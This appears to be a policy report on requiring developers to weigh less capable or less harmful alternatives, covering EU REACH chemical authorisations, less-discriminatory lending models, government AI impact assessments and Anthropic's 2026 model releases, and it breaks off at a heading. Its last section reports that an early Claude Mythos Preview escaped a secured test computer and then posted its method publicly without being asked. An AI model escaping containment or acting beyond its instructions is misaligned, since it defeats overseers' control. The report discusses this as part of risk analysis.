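The General Court had annulled the authorization with immediate effect because it thought this would end sales and protect people's health. But the annulment made the company an applicant awaiting a decision again. Because it had applied on time, it could keep selling, now without the limits in the 2016 decision. The Court of Justice therefore kept the unlawful authorization in effect until the Commission made a new decision.

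The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 17.3.2022* (2022) refused the authorization more than eight years after the application. By then the company, now called DCL Corporation, had been able to sell the pigments for at least some uses for nearly seven years after the sunset date.

### What the system has achieved

The best evidence on the system as a whole comes from ECHA's *Socio-economic impacts of REACH authorisations* (2021), which covers applications up to December 2020.

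| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Applications | 213, from 346 applicants, for 340 uses |
| Average cost of applying | About €200,000 per use, or roughly €320,000 per application |
| Average time before the next review | Applicants proposed 11.5 years; ECHA's committees recommended 8.8 |
| Listed substances that attracted no application by the deadline | 15 of 43 |
| Change in the amount applied for when 24 authorizations came up for review | Down 97 percent |

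The cost figures come from a survey that 40 percent of applicants answered. Fees made up about a quarter of the total, and most of the rest paid for staff and consultants.

ECHA treats the last two rows as strong evidence that companies found substitutes. Many probably did, since a company that can switch cheaply has little reason to spend €200,000 on an application. But some may have dropped the product or moved production outside the EU. ECHA also had no comparison group to show how far use would have fallen without the duty. Even so, the evidence that this duty changes products is more direct than anything available for NEPA's alternatives requirement.

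Refusals seem to be rare, although a brief search found no official rate. The European Commission's *REACH Authorisation Decisions* (2026) records the refusal for the lead pigments. The Commission also refused to let a company use coal tar pitch in clay shooting targets, because the company had not shown that the benefits outweighed the risks. A refusal rate would understate the system's effect because it would leave out companies that never applied and those that withdrew, as several did with DEHP, a chemical that softens plastic.

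Applicants also tend to overstate the benefits of continued use. For carcinogens, they put the total at €41.4 billion a year, while ECHA's committees accepted only €8.7 billion. Some had counted all the revenue from a product instead of what society would lose without it. That loss is small if a good substitute exists, so a company that overlooks one will also exaggerate the benefits.

### Broad applications and slow decisions

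Critics have objected most to broad "upstream" applications, in which a manufacturer or importer applies on behalf of its customers. These applications can save small firms the cost of applying separately, but they may cover thousands of workplaces that the applicant knows little about. The lead pigment application covered products as different as steel bridges and containers for pharmaceutical waste. A substitute might work for one and not the other, yet the Commission had to judge these uses in broad groups. ECHA found that applicants struggled particularly to estimate the benefits across a whole sector, and that upstream applications had become less popular.

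ClientEarth, an environmental law group, argues that the Commission often granted authorizations even though suitable alternatives were on the market. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, told the Commission to hold applicants to their burden of proof and prioritize rejecting applications with too little information. The Commission blamed its delays mainly on the number of applications and disagreements among member states. It also denied being lenient, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission will be more transparent in its decisions*.

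There were so many applications to use chromium VI that the Commission asked ECHA to prepare a restriction, a general rule for the whole EU that could replace many separate decisions. An AI regulator that received hundreds of similar applications might also do better to set one rule for a whole class of uses.

The Commission had planned to reform REACH more widely, but its internal review board rejected a draft in September 2025. On 27 April 2026, Commissioner Jessika Roswall told the European Parliament that the Commission would not propose the reform, because companies needed legal certainty. The National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) concludes that changes to the authorization procedure no longer appear to be under consideration. The Commission can still amend the technical annexes, but as of September 2026 it was not yet clear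 which changes it would pursue (Lorusso, *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?*, 2026).

### Applying the rule to AI developers

The burden of proof would be the easiest part of the European rule to copy, since a frontier developer already holds the evidence about its own smaller models. But the inflated benefit estimates suggest that a regulator would need enough expertise to check the developer's figures.

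Rivals could provide evidence that a substitute exists. In *The Court of Justice of the European Union supports Sweden* (2019), the Swedish Chemicals Agency welcomed the first ruling as good for companies already developing less dangerous alternatives. A company selling a small model for reading medical files would have a similar reason to tell regulators that the benefits office did not need a frontier model. Its evidence would need checking too, since the company would profit from a refusal.

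A general-purpose model has even more varied uses than a pigment, and its developer cannot list them all in advance. Dividing the duty would probably be better. The developer could compare its models on broad types of task and on the risks of releasing them, and deployers in high-stakes fields could show why their use requires the stronger model. The benefits office can test two models on its own claims much more easily than the developer can.

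The rule that lets companies keep selling while they wait for a decision would not suit AI. A model could be obsolete before the regulator decided, and a refusal would come too late if the weights had already been published. Banning release until the regulator approves would avoid these problems but would also delay models that turn out to be safe. A short, fixed deadline for the decision would shorten that delay, provided the regulator could meet it.

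The list of hazardous substances would be the hardest part to copy. Toxicologists have established tests for whether a chemical causes cancer, and a pigment's toxicity does not change from one batch of paint to the next. For some carcinogens, ECHA publishes formulas that convert workers' exposure into an expected number of cancer cases. There is no agreed way to convert a model's skill at writing malware into an expected number of cyberattacks, and that skill can change when someone gives the model new tools. Regulators would therefore struggle to decide which models need authorization and how much safer an alternative would be.

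When ECHA's committees cannot predict how much harm a chemical will do, they use a rougher measure, comparing the chemical's benefits with the amount that escapes into the environment. An AI regulator could similarly start by comparing models' scores on the same tests of dangerous abilities. But a lower score would not be enough to show that a model was safer, because weaker models can also do harm by making mistakes. Under REACH, the Commission has to consider whether switching to an alternative would reduce the overall risk. For the benefits office, that would mean counting the claims that last year's model wrongly rejects as well as the ways someone could misuse the frontier model.

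## Lending models and the search for a less discriminatory algorithm

A lender can train hundreds of models on the same data to predict who will repay a loan. Some will be about as accurate as the one it uses now but turn down fewer applicants from a disadvantaged group. US discrimination law has long given lenders a reason to look for such models, though federal regulators have largely abandoned that policy since 2025.

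### Disparate impact in three steps

Federal law forbids intentional discrimination in employment, housing and credit. Under a doctrine called disparate impact, it can also forbid a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages one group without good reason. The Supreme Court first set out the doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a case about education and test requirements that kept Black workers out of better jobs.

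A disparate impact case has three steps:

1. The person suing shows that a practice has an unequal effect. For example, a lender's model approves a smaller share of Black applicants than of white ones.
2. The lender shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting who will default.
3. The person suing can still win by showing that another practice would meet the same need with a less unequal effect. Lawyers call this a less discriminatory alternative.

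The duty is substantive, because a lender that refuses a suitable alternative can lose in court. But the person suing usually has to find the alternative, and a rejected applicant is unlikely to have the lender's data or the skills to build a competing model. REACH avoids this problem by making the company prove that no substitute exists.

### Why equally accurate models differ

*Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) uses a group of ten people to explain why equally accurate alternatives to a model are so common. A model that is 90 percent accurate is wrong about one of the ten, so ten models could each be wrong about a different person and still be equally accurate. Researchers call the existence of such models "model multiplicity". With thousands of applicants, there are vastly more ways to distribute the mistakes. If one model wrongly rejects mostly women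 and another wrongly rejects men and women equally often, the two will approve women at different rates even if their accuracy is the same.

These different models result from ordinary development choices, such as which inputs to use, how to divide the data, and even which random number starts the training. In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) trained about four million small models on public data. The gap between groups often varied by about 20 percent from the best model to the worst, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5 percent.

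### The proposed duty to search

Black and colleagues argue that lenders, employers and landlords should have to search for less discriminatory models before they deploy one. Developers already train and compare many candidates, so they can add another measure to the comparison with little extra work. But if they look only at accuracy, they will probably miss the fairer models.

Courts could impose this duty by requiring a lender to show, as part of its business justification, that it made a reasonable search. Regulators could also write the duty into new rules. The paper acknowledges that no court had considered the idea. It limits the duty to algorithms because developers can compare two models on the same metrics, which is much harder to do with two interview procedures.

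A firm would need four things:

- a way to collect or estimate applicants' race, sex and other protected characteristics
- tests for unequal effects, both before deployment and afterwards
- a search process, with a written explanation of why the firm stopped when it did
- a process for deciding when to adopt an alternative, and for putting it into use

How much searching is reasonable would depend on the cost, proven industry practice and the size of the disparity. A firm could not defend a bad model by pointing to the money already spent on it. That limit would help counter the pressure that Judge Wright described in the breeder case.

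The authors object that most proposals for audits and impact assessments require a firm to document a problem but not to fix it. The duty they propose goes further than Selbst's algorithmic impact statement because it requires the firm to adopt the alternative. They can ask for this partly because they define the alternative narrowly, as a model that performs as well as the original for practical purposes. Adoption is harder to require when the fairer model performs slightly worse.

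### How a search works

Suppose a lender tests its current model, A, and four new candidates on 10,000 past loans whose outcomes it knows. Of the borrowers, 9,000 belong to the majority group and 1,000 to a minority group.

| Model | Accuracy | Majority borrowers approved | Minority borrowers approved | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (current) | 90.0% | 80% | 60% | 20 |
| B | 89.8% | 80% | 65% | 15 |
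| C | 89.5% | 79% | 70% | 9 |
| D | 89.6% | 80% | 62% | 18 |
| E | 87.5% | 78% | 76% | 2 |

The lender plots accuracy against the gap. It can discard D because B is more accurate and has a smaller gap. It then sets a tolerance, the most accuracy it is willing to lose, and chooses the model with the smallest gap within that limit.

With a tolerance of zero, the lender keeps A. A tolerance of 0.3 points leads to B, 0.6 points to C, and 3 points to E. Switching from A to C would mean making 50 more wrong predictions and approving 100 more minority borrowers and 90 fewer majority borrowers. The lender can't determine from the table whether that is a good trade, so someone has to choose the tolerance and defend it.

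The lender should choose the tolerance before seeing the results. Otherwise it could look at the table, decide that it prefers A, and then set the tolerance at 0.1.

One way to set the tolerance is to use the test's margin of error. If the lender tested A on another 10,000 similar loans, the result would be within 0.3 points of 90 percent about two times in three, and within 0.6 points about 95 percent of the time. A lender that accepts this uncertainty about its own model might find it hard to reject B for being 0.2 points worse. The two sides in the best-documented search of a real lending model disagreed over this same argument.

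### The Upstart monitorship

Upstart is a lending platform that uses machine learning and unusual data, including borrowers' education, to help decide who gets a loan and at what price. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, raised concerns that this could hurt graduates of historically Black colleges. Upstart reached an agreement with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let the law firm Relman Colfax test its model as an independent monitor.

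The monitor found no evidence that any single input was a proxy for race, but the model approved Black applicants at a meaningfully lower rate than white ones. The monitor then searched for alternatives by removing different combinations of inputs and adjusting the training settings.

Upstart rates its models with a confidential error score, where lower is better. The monitor estimated that the current model's average score had a margin of error of 10 points at the two-in-three confidence level and 20 points at the 95 percent level. It proposed accepting any alternative that scored no more than 10 points worse and did not create new problems for other groups.

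| Compared with Upstart's existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error score | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Approval gap for Black and Hispanic applicants | Smaller | Smaller still; every group's approval rate at least 90% of the comparison group's |
| Loans that applicants accept | Up 3.7% | Up 10.5% |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | Down 3.6% | Down 12.2% |

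Relman Colfax would probably have recommended Model 2 but not Model 4. But by the time Relman Colfax finished this work in September 2022, Upstart had replaced the model being tested. Black and colleagues, two of whom advised the Legal Defense Fund during the monitorship, take this as a reason to require companies to search for less discriminatory models during development.

Upstart and the monitor never agreed on the tolerance. According to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's other recommendations but argued that this one would reduce its model's accuracy too much. Upstart depends on outside lenders and investors, who care a great deal about how well it predicts risk. The profit estimates give this argument some support, since Upstart would have earned more in fees while its partners earned less.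 But the estimates assume that the existing model's predictions were exactly right, and the monitor had found that the model predicted too many defaults.

Upstart also objected to the monitor's statistical method. Upstart compares two models directly on the same data, which can reveal small differences that the monitor's method ignores. Suppose models A and B in the example disagree on 60 of the 10,000 loans, and A is right on 40 of those. If the models were equally good, a split that uneven would happen only about 1 percent of the time. So A is probably better, even though B's score is well within A's margin of error.

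The monitor replied that a real difference may still be too small to matter in practice. It tested this by training two models on older loans. The alternative scored 8.9 points worse on loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the monitor had used some of the later data to choose the alternative's inputs.

Upstart's method is better for testing whether one model is more accurate than another. The monitor was right that this does not show whether the loss of accuracy is acceptable, but neither does the margin of error. That margin shrinks as a lender tests on more data, so the monitor's rule would allow a smaller loss at a lender with more loans, even if the business consequences were the same. The monitor calculated that more rounds of testing would have cut Upstart's margin from 10 points to about 5, and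 Model 2's loss would only just have fallen within it.

The monitor also suggested comparing the loss in accuracy with the losses the company accepts elsewhere, which seems a better test. Some lenders do not rebuild a model until its accuracy measure has fallen by 5 percent, so they have little basis for calling a smaller loss from a fairer model unacceptable. Upstart does fairly well on this test. It typically updates its model for a gain of as little as one point, which suggests that 4.8 points mattered to it.

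But tolerating no loss of performance would make most searches pointless. Developers tune the existing model to score well on one measure, so alternatives often score slightly lower on it. Relman Colfax warned that a lender insisting on equal performance would rarely if ever adopt an alternative, and that its testing could become "window-dressing". Upstart said its stricter approach could still reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify this. The EU's Court of Justice had similar concerns when it ruled out requiring zero performance loss from alternatives to the lead pigments.

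### Whether the search can be complete

Critics of a duty to search say the search would never end, since the next model might always be better. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, found some mathematical support for this. They proved that deciding whether a less discriminatory model exists is NP-hard, which means no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time. But they also showed that a lender with full information about its applicants could efficiently find a model very close to the best one. A law could therefore excuse a lender that missed only a tiny improvement.

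Hays and colleagues offer a rule for when to stop. After training each model, the lender calculates an upper limit on how much one more would be expected to reduce the gap. This is the chance that the next model beats the best so far, multiplied by the likely size of the improvement. The lender stops when

expected reduction in the gap ≤ *c* / *b*

where *c* is the cost of training one more model and *b* is the value of reducing the gap by one unit. If another model costs $50 and the lender values a one-point reduction at $10,000, it can stop once the expected gain is below 0.005 points. A regulator could also work backwards from the point where a lender stopped, to see how little it must have valued a smaller gap.

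In their tests, after about 60 models, each new one added a gain of only hundredths of a percent. Sixty would be a poor legal standard, though. The tests used samples of only 3,000 people, while lenders often have hundreds of thousands of records or more. Black and colleagues also cite a testing company that found no suitable alternative in 100 searches but found some in 300. And retraining the same kind of model many times does little to show what different inputs might achieve.

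Training all four million models cost about $165 in computing. No developer can retrain a frontier model 60 times, so an AI developer would mostly compare models and restrictions that already exist. This search would be less thorough, but the developer could not object that it was endless.

### Whether the gains last

A model can look fair on one set of data by luck. To see how often this happens, Laufer and colleagues trained up to 100 versions of a model, picked the one with the smallest gap on one set of data, and measured its gap again on new data. They did this with two public datasets.

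On the larger dataset, which records people's incomes, the gains held up on new data. The chosen model's gap was 0.6 to 4.5 points smaller than the average candidate's, depending on the type of model. Some types also became more useful to the lender, while others became less useful. On a much smaller set of German credit records, where the gap was small to begin with, the search produced no reliable improvement. It picked the model that was fairest on the new data less than 2 percent of the time, about as often as a random choice among 100 models would.

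A lender acting in good faith will therefore sometimes reject a model that later proves fairer. The paper concludes that courts should be wary of punishing firms for this. The Supreme Court was similarly wary of judging decisions in hindsight in *Vermont Yankee*.

Hindsight also makes it too easy to attack a model. Someone suing a lender may be able to get data on the people its model has assessed since deployment. They could then propose a rule that approves everyone in the old data who repaid and everyone in the new data. This rule has perfect accuracy on the old data and no gap in approval rates on the new data, but it is useless for choosing future borrowers. Laufer and colleagues therefore argue that courts should ask how an alternative would reasonably be expected to perform on people outside the data. That requires judgment, because a complicated model may have memorized its data,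 while a simpler one with worse scores would do better in use.

Another objection is that accuracy requires a gap in approval rates when one group repays more often than another. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 people in one group would repay, and 600 of 1,000 in the other. A perfect model would approve exactly those people, leaving a gap of 20 percentage points. Closing it would take 200 wrong decisions, which would reduce accuracy to 90 percent. But if the lender's current model is 85 percent accurate, this limit does not prevent the lender from closing the gap without losing accuracy. Laufer and colleagues prove a general version of this result and conclude that the limit rarely matters in practice. They add that even when a combination of accuracy and fairness is theoretically possible, no one may be able to build a model that achieves it.

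### The law in December 2026

Federal regulators never issued detailed rules requiring lenders to search for less discriminatory models. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces lending law, came closest. In 2023 one of its officials called rigorous searches a critical part of complying with that law, and by mid-2024 the agency had told lenders to develop a process for considering such models.

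Federal policy then reversed. An executive order of 23 April 2025 directed agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement, according to National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* (2026). A year later, the CFPB published a final rule amending Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The regulation had recognized disparate impact since 1977 under the name "effects test". The new text, quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026), says the Act "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies".

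The CFPB had never taken this position before, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). Most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received opposed the rule, but the agency adopted it unchanged only about five months after proposing it, with an effective date of 21 July 2026.

Two advocacy groups and two companies that test credit models for bias sued in May. One of the companies, BLDS, had worked on the Upstart monitorship. The companies have a financial interest in the outcome, because lenders that no longer fear disparate impact claims will buy less testing. National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws* reports that the plaintiffs did not seek a preliminary injunction to stop the rule from taking effect. A brief search found no ruling by early December.

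Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of the Act. The CFPB noted that the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and state laws on disparate impact remain unchanged, according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). In employment, Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute, so an executive order cannot repeal it. But if federal agencies stop bringing these cases, enforcement will depend on private lawsuits and the states.

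American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* lists California, Massachusetts and New Jersey among the states that keep strict anti-discrimination rules. Of these, New Jersey appears to come closest to explicitly requiring a search. Laufer and colleagues include its guidance on algorithmic discrimination among official statements that firms should look for less discriminatory alternatives while developing an algorithm. A nationwide lender may decide to keep searching because it could need the results to defend its model in those states.

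## Government AI rules that ask whether another method would do

Some governments already require their own agencies to explain why they want to use AI for a decision when a simpler method might work. These rules are the closest existing equivalent to an alternatives record. Agencies' published answers suggest what such a record would look like if nobody checked it closely.

### One sentence in a 2024 memo

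In March 2024, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how federal agencies are run, set rules for how those agencies use AI. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10, applied its strictest requirements to AI whose output was a principal basis for decisions affecting people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency had to write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, expected benefit, risks and data.

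Alternatives came up only in the part about benefits. Agencies were supposed to support the expected benefit with figures showing, for example, lower costs or shorter waits. If they couldn't, they could use a qualitative analysis instead. That analysis "should" show a positive outcome and show that AI was "better suited to accomplish the relevant task as compared to alternative strategies".

This was a weak requirement. OMB wrote "must" elsewhere in the same passage, so "should" reads as advice. The sentence also applied only to benefits that an agency could not measure, which are the hardest to compare. If a federal benefits agency found that a frontier model cut the average wait from 90 days to 60, it would not have to compare the model with anything, even if a simple program could have cut the wait to 62.

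OMB did not define "alternative strategies". Since an agency had to show that AI was better suited to the task, the phrase most naturally refers to methods other than AI, not to other AI models.

Other parts of the memo limited the agency's choice more. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks, the agency "should not use the AI". Officials who had not helped develop the system had to review this comparison. For AI that affected rights, agencies also had to let people opt out and deal with a human instead, where practicable. Keeping a human alternative would also give an agency a current baseline for judging the AI.

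The memo bound only federal agencies, so it would not have covered the state benefits office. OMB encouraged agencies to consider the same practices when awarding grants, but did not require them to.

Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to comply or stop using the AI, unless they obtained an extension or a waiver. Some public commenters wanted OMB to tie agencies' budgets to compliance. OMB's reply to comments, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), declined to commit to such penalties in advance.

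### What the 2025 memo kept

OMB replaced the memo on 3 April 2025, four months after that deadline. The new memo, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), gave agencies another year to document compliance. It merged the rights and safety categories into one, "high-impact AI".

Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that much of the structure survived, including chief AI officers, governance boards and public inventories of AI uses. The rules on comparing and rejecting AI changed more.

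| Subject | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with other methods | Should show that AI suits the task better than alternative strategies, if the benefit cannot be measured | Must assess the benefit "as compared to existing agency processes" |
| Doing without AI | No separate requirement in the impact assessment | Must document the potential impacts "of using or not using AI" |
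| Benefits that do not outweigh the risks | Agency should not use the AI | No equivalent rule, but the agency must stop if it cannot properly reduce the risks |
| Independent reviewer | Must check that the benefits outweigh the risks | Must identify concerns and gaps for the official who accepts the risk |
| Human alternative | Opt-out where practicable, for AI that affects rights | Human review and appeal when appropriate; opt-out only in pilots, when possible |

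The new wording is stronger in one respect because it makes the comparison mandatory, even when the agency has measured the benefit. The agency must also consider not using AI, an option that resembles NEPA's no-action alternative.

But an existing process is only one alternative, and often a poor one. If the benefits office followed M-25-21, it would compare the frontier model with its caseworkers and their current backlog. Almost any software might look good in that comparison. The office would not have to consider using last year's model or giving the caseworkers a program that checks whether files are complete.

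The memo's only preference for simpler models is in a different section. Agencies' internal policies "should aim to advance using models" that need less data and computing power and are easier to explain, "where possible". This is close to asking for the smallest adequate model, but agencies don't have to record whether they looked for one.

M-25-21 also exempts pilots of limited scale and duration, if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. A pilot would be a good time to test a frontier model and a weaker one on the same claims. But if the agency tests only the frontier model, its staff may have built their work around it by the time anyone writes the assessment.

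The chief AI officer can waive any of the minimum practices, although the agency must publish a summary of each waiver and its justification. The officer's incentives therefore matter. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes these officials as "change agents and AI advocates", which is an awkward role for someone who may have to conclude that an agency does not need AI.

Just before the new memo came out, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2025) recommended an "AI Fit Assessment" that would include evidence of the system's advantages over alternatives for the specific use. Unlike OMB's comparison with existing processes, this could cover tools the agency had not yet tried.

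### Canada's questionnaire

Canada directly asks its federal departments about alternatives. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department to complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it puts an automated decision system into production.

The assessment is an online questionnaire. The current version has 65 questions about risk and 41 about ways to reduce it, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The score places the system in one of four impact levels, and higher levels require stronger safeguards.

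The form includes the question, "Have alternative non-automated processes been considered?" Only departments that answer yes must explain why they preferred automation. Departments must also describe what would happen if they did not deploy the system.

A spring 2025 revision improved the baseline for comparison. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) lists separate questions on the program's current performance and how the system would change it. It also tells departments to explain why they chose their model. This encourages them to compare models, but a department could answer by praising only the one it picked.

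A poor explanation from the department does not affect the score. As Johnson and Heidari describe in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), the website scores answers to the closed questions as the user enters them. In the completed forms, answering "yes" to whether alternatives were considered adds no points.

The questionnaire's users include the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (Kaye, 2024, *AI Governance on the Ground*). Two published assessments show how much the answers vary.

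The weaker answer concerns employment insurance. Officials recalculate a claim when new information arrives, which creates about 300,000 cases a year. Employment and Social Development Canada trained a model to predict which recalculations would change someone's benefit, so that it could close the rest. Its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* says that the department considered non-automated processes. The stated reason for preferring automation begins with the model's aim to "reduce the backlog of recalculation work items".

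The department repeats this paragraph word for word as its answer to five other questions on the form, including one about the model's effect on people's rights. The paragraph describes what the department hoped the model would do but does not name an alternative. Elsewhere the department reports that the model correctly identifies claims with no change in benefits 90 percent of the time, and acknowledges that the worst error would be to miss someone who was owed more money. The form gives no comparable figure for officers or for a simple rule, so a reader can't tell whether 90 percent is good.

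Canada's immigration department (IRCC), which wanted to process work permits faster, gave the better answer. According to its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023), it analyzed the strengths and weaknesses of automating permits for recent graduates and concluded that automation would bring "greater improvements in processing speed and a more efficient use of program resources".

This answer at least cites a specific analysis, which someone could ask to see. But the form does not include the analysis, name the other options or give any results. The assessment also covers a second tool, for other work permits, while the cited analysis was only about the graduate program. A full answer might have compared the tools with hiring temporary officers, giving the cost, processing time and error rate of each. A brief search of a few of the assessments found no published Canadian answer that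 did this.

The immigration tools are a good example of a limited system. They use rules that staff wrote, not machine learning, and they can find an applicant eligible but can never refuse one or recommend a refusal. Officers handle the complicated cases and make every final decision. The benefits office could use a similar design to approve straightforward disability claims. The department did not explain on the form why it chose rules over a learned model, because that version of the questionnaire had no question about it.

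Canada sensibly asks departments to complete the questionnaire when they begin designing a system and again before they launch it. But departments publish the second version. By then, they have built the system and have little reason to write favorably about the options they rejected.

### Data protection, UNESCO and frugal AI

Three other tests raise a similar question for different reasons. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organization to assess the "necessity and proportionality" of any use of personal data that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment, a 2023 questionnaire mainly for public bodies that buy AI, asks whether they considered non-algorithmic options and why they preferred AI. In its 2024 specification for "frugal" AI, AFNOR, the French standards body, asks organizations to show that they need AI instead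 of something that uses fewer resources.

| Rule | Who must answer | What they compare | Who reads the answer | What follows from a bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 | US federal agencies using high-impact AI | AI with the existing process | An internal reviewer, the official who accepts the risk, and OMB if it asks | The agency must stop using AI that does not meet the minimum practices |
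| Canada's assessment | Federal departments automating decisions | Automation with non-automated processes | Treasury Board staff and the public | No change to the score |
| GDPR assessment | Public and private organizations planning high-risk uses of personal data | The planned use with less intrusive ways to meet the purpose | The organization's data protection officer, if it has one, and sometimes the regulator | The regulator can order changes, ban the use or impose a fine |
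| UNESCO's questionnaire | Nobody, unless they adopt it | AI with non-algorithmic options | Whoever the organization chooses | Nothing automatic |
| AFNOR's specification | Nobody, unless they adopt it | AI with less resource-intensive solutions, and heavier models with lighter ones | Mainly customers and partners | The organization has no good basis for calling its service frugal |

Of these rules, only the GDPR covers private companies and gives a regulator real power over them. As a template for an alternatives record, it has two drawbacks. Organizations do not have to publish their assessments, so outsiders may never see the comparison. The test also concerns personal data, not how capable the model is. For the benefits office, running a small model on its own computers might count as less intrusive than sending medical files to an outside company. But if a weaker and a stronger model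 handled the files in the same way, the GDPR would give the office little reason to prefer the weaker one.

The law is also unclear on how much worse a less intrusive option may perform. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted one of the GDPR's legal grounds for using data. It asked whether the company could reasonably achieve its aim "just as effectively" by less intrusive means. That seems to leave less room for a slightly worse alternative than the same court allowed in the lead pigments case.

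AFNOR's specification comes closest to comparing models by size, but its purpose is to save energy and materials. Saving resources often means using a less capable model, but the two aims can conflict. For example, a small model trained to find software vulnerabilities might use little electricity and still be dangerous.

### What outsiders can see

Neither OMB memo requires agencies to publish their impact assessments, and a brief search found no completed American answers about alternatives to compare with the Canadian ones. The public has to rely mostly on the inventories, where agencies list their uses of AI and answer questions about each. For high-impact uses, an entry can show whether the agency completed an impact assessment, but not which options the agency compared.

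Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, traced entries through the 2023, 2024 and 2025 inventories. The number of entries grew from 710 to 3,611 over that period, and agencies left fewer required answers blank. But the entries had no permanent identifiers, so the researchers had to match systems by name and description.

Of the 272 uses that agencies classified as affecting rights or safety in 2024, 44 were no longer in the high-impact category in 2025. For most of the 44, the agency gave no reason or used a template sentence. Some of the changes may have been right, since an agency could have classified a harmless system too cautiously the first time. But the new definition covers the same kinds of effects as the old ones, so it is unlikely to explain many of the changes.

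An agency could also escape the duty to compare an AI system with the existing process by arguing that the AI was not a principal basis for its decisions. Both memos make this harder by listing uses that agencies must presume to be covered, such as deciding who gets federal benefits. Data & Society supported this approach in its comments on the 2023 draft of the first memo, because it spares agencies from repeating risk assessments where the harms are well known. But agencies can still rebut the presumption in writing, so an alternatives law would need someone outside the agency to check the rebuttals.

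The inventories have other gaps. Das and colleagues cite a GAO review that found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20 inventories. They also report that nearly half of agencies' compliance plans for the 2024 memo did not explain how the agency would make its inventory comprehensive. A brief search found no similar review of the plans or waivers that agencies published under M-25-21.

Poor answers are common in government impact assessments generally. The Scottish Government's literature review *Impact assessment in governments* reports that officials often do only the minimum. It cites a 2020 OECD finding that Dutch officials tended to complete their assessments of new regulations late, when there was little room to consider alternatives.

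Sharing the work might help. After a pilot of fundamental rights assessments for algorithms, the Government of the Netherlands (2024) suggested streamlining the assessments where several municipalities use the same algorithm. State benefits offices could jointly pay for one careful test of a frontier model against last year's model and a simple file checker. Each office would then need only a smaller test on its own claims, and would have less reason to copy a paragraph about its backlog instead of testing alternatives.

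## Anthropic's 2026 releases and the use of a weaker fallback model

No law required Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to compare its strongest 2026 models with less capable alternatives before releasing them, but it considered some anyway. It withheld one model from the public, then released the next in a form that passes risky requests to an older, weaker model. It also published hundreds of pages of test results, far more than most government agencies publish about the AI they use.

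### Withholding Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. In testing, the model had found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and worked out how to exploit them without human help. This skill could help defenders repair their software or help attackers break in. Anthropic therefore gave the model only to selected organizations that maintain important software, through a program called Project Glasswing, and its terms of use limited them to cybersecurity work.

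Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the company's report on the model's abilities and risks, notes that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to withhold the model. That policy is Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the company judged to be low for this model. Anthropic was more cautious than its policy required, but because the decision did not follow from a written rule, outsiders could not tell how dangerous a future model would have to be for Anthropic to withhold it too.

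The company also found that Mythos Preview was its best-aligned model on nearly every measure, meaning that it behaved most reliably as Anthropic intended. Yet Anthropic thought the model probably posed a greater alignment-related risk than any it had released before. It compared the model to an expert mountain guide, who may be more careful than a novice but can put clients in more danger, because they hire the expert for harder climbs. People likewise give a more capable model harder tasks and watch it less closely, and it can do more damage when something goes wrong. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to try to escape from a secured computer and message the researcher running the test. The model succeeded, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked.

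An office that compares a newer model with an older, weaker one only by how often each misbehaves may choose the more harmful model. Suppose the older model damages something once in 1,000 tasks, at an average cost of $1,000, while the newer one does so once in 10,000 tasks, at an average cost of $50,000. The newer model misbehaves a tenth as often, but its expected damage is $5 per task instead of $1.

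### One model in two forms

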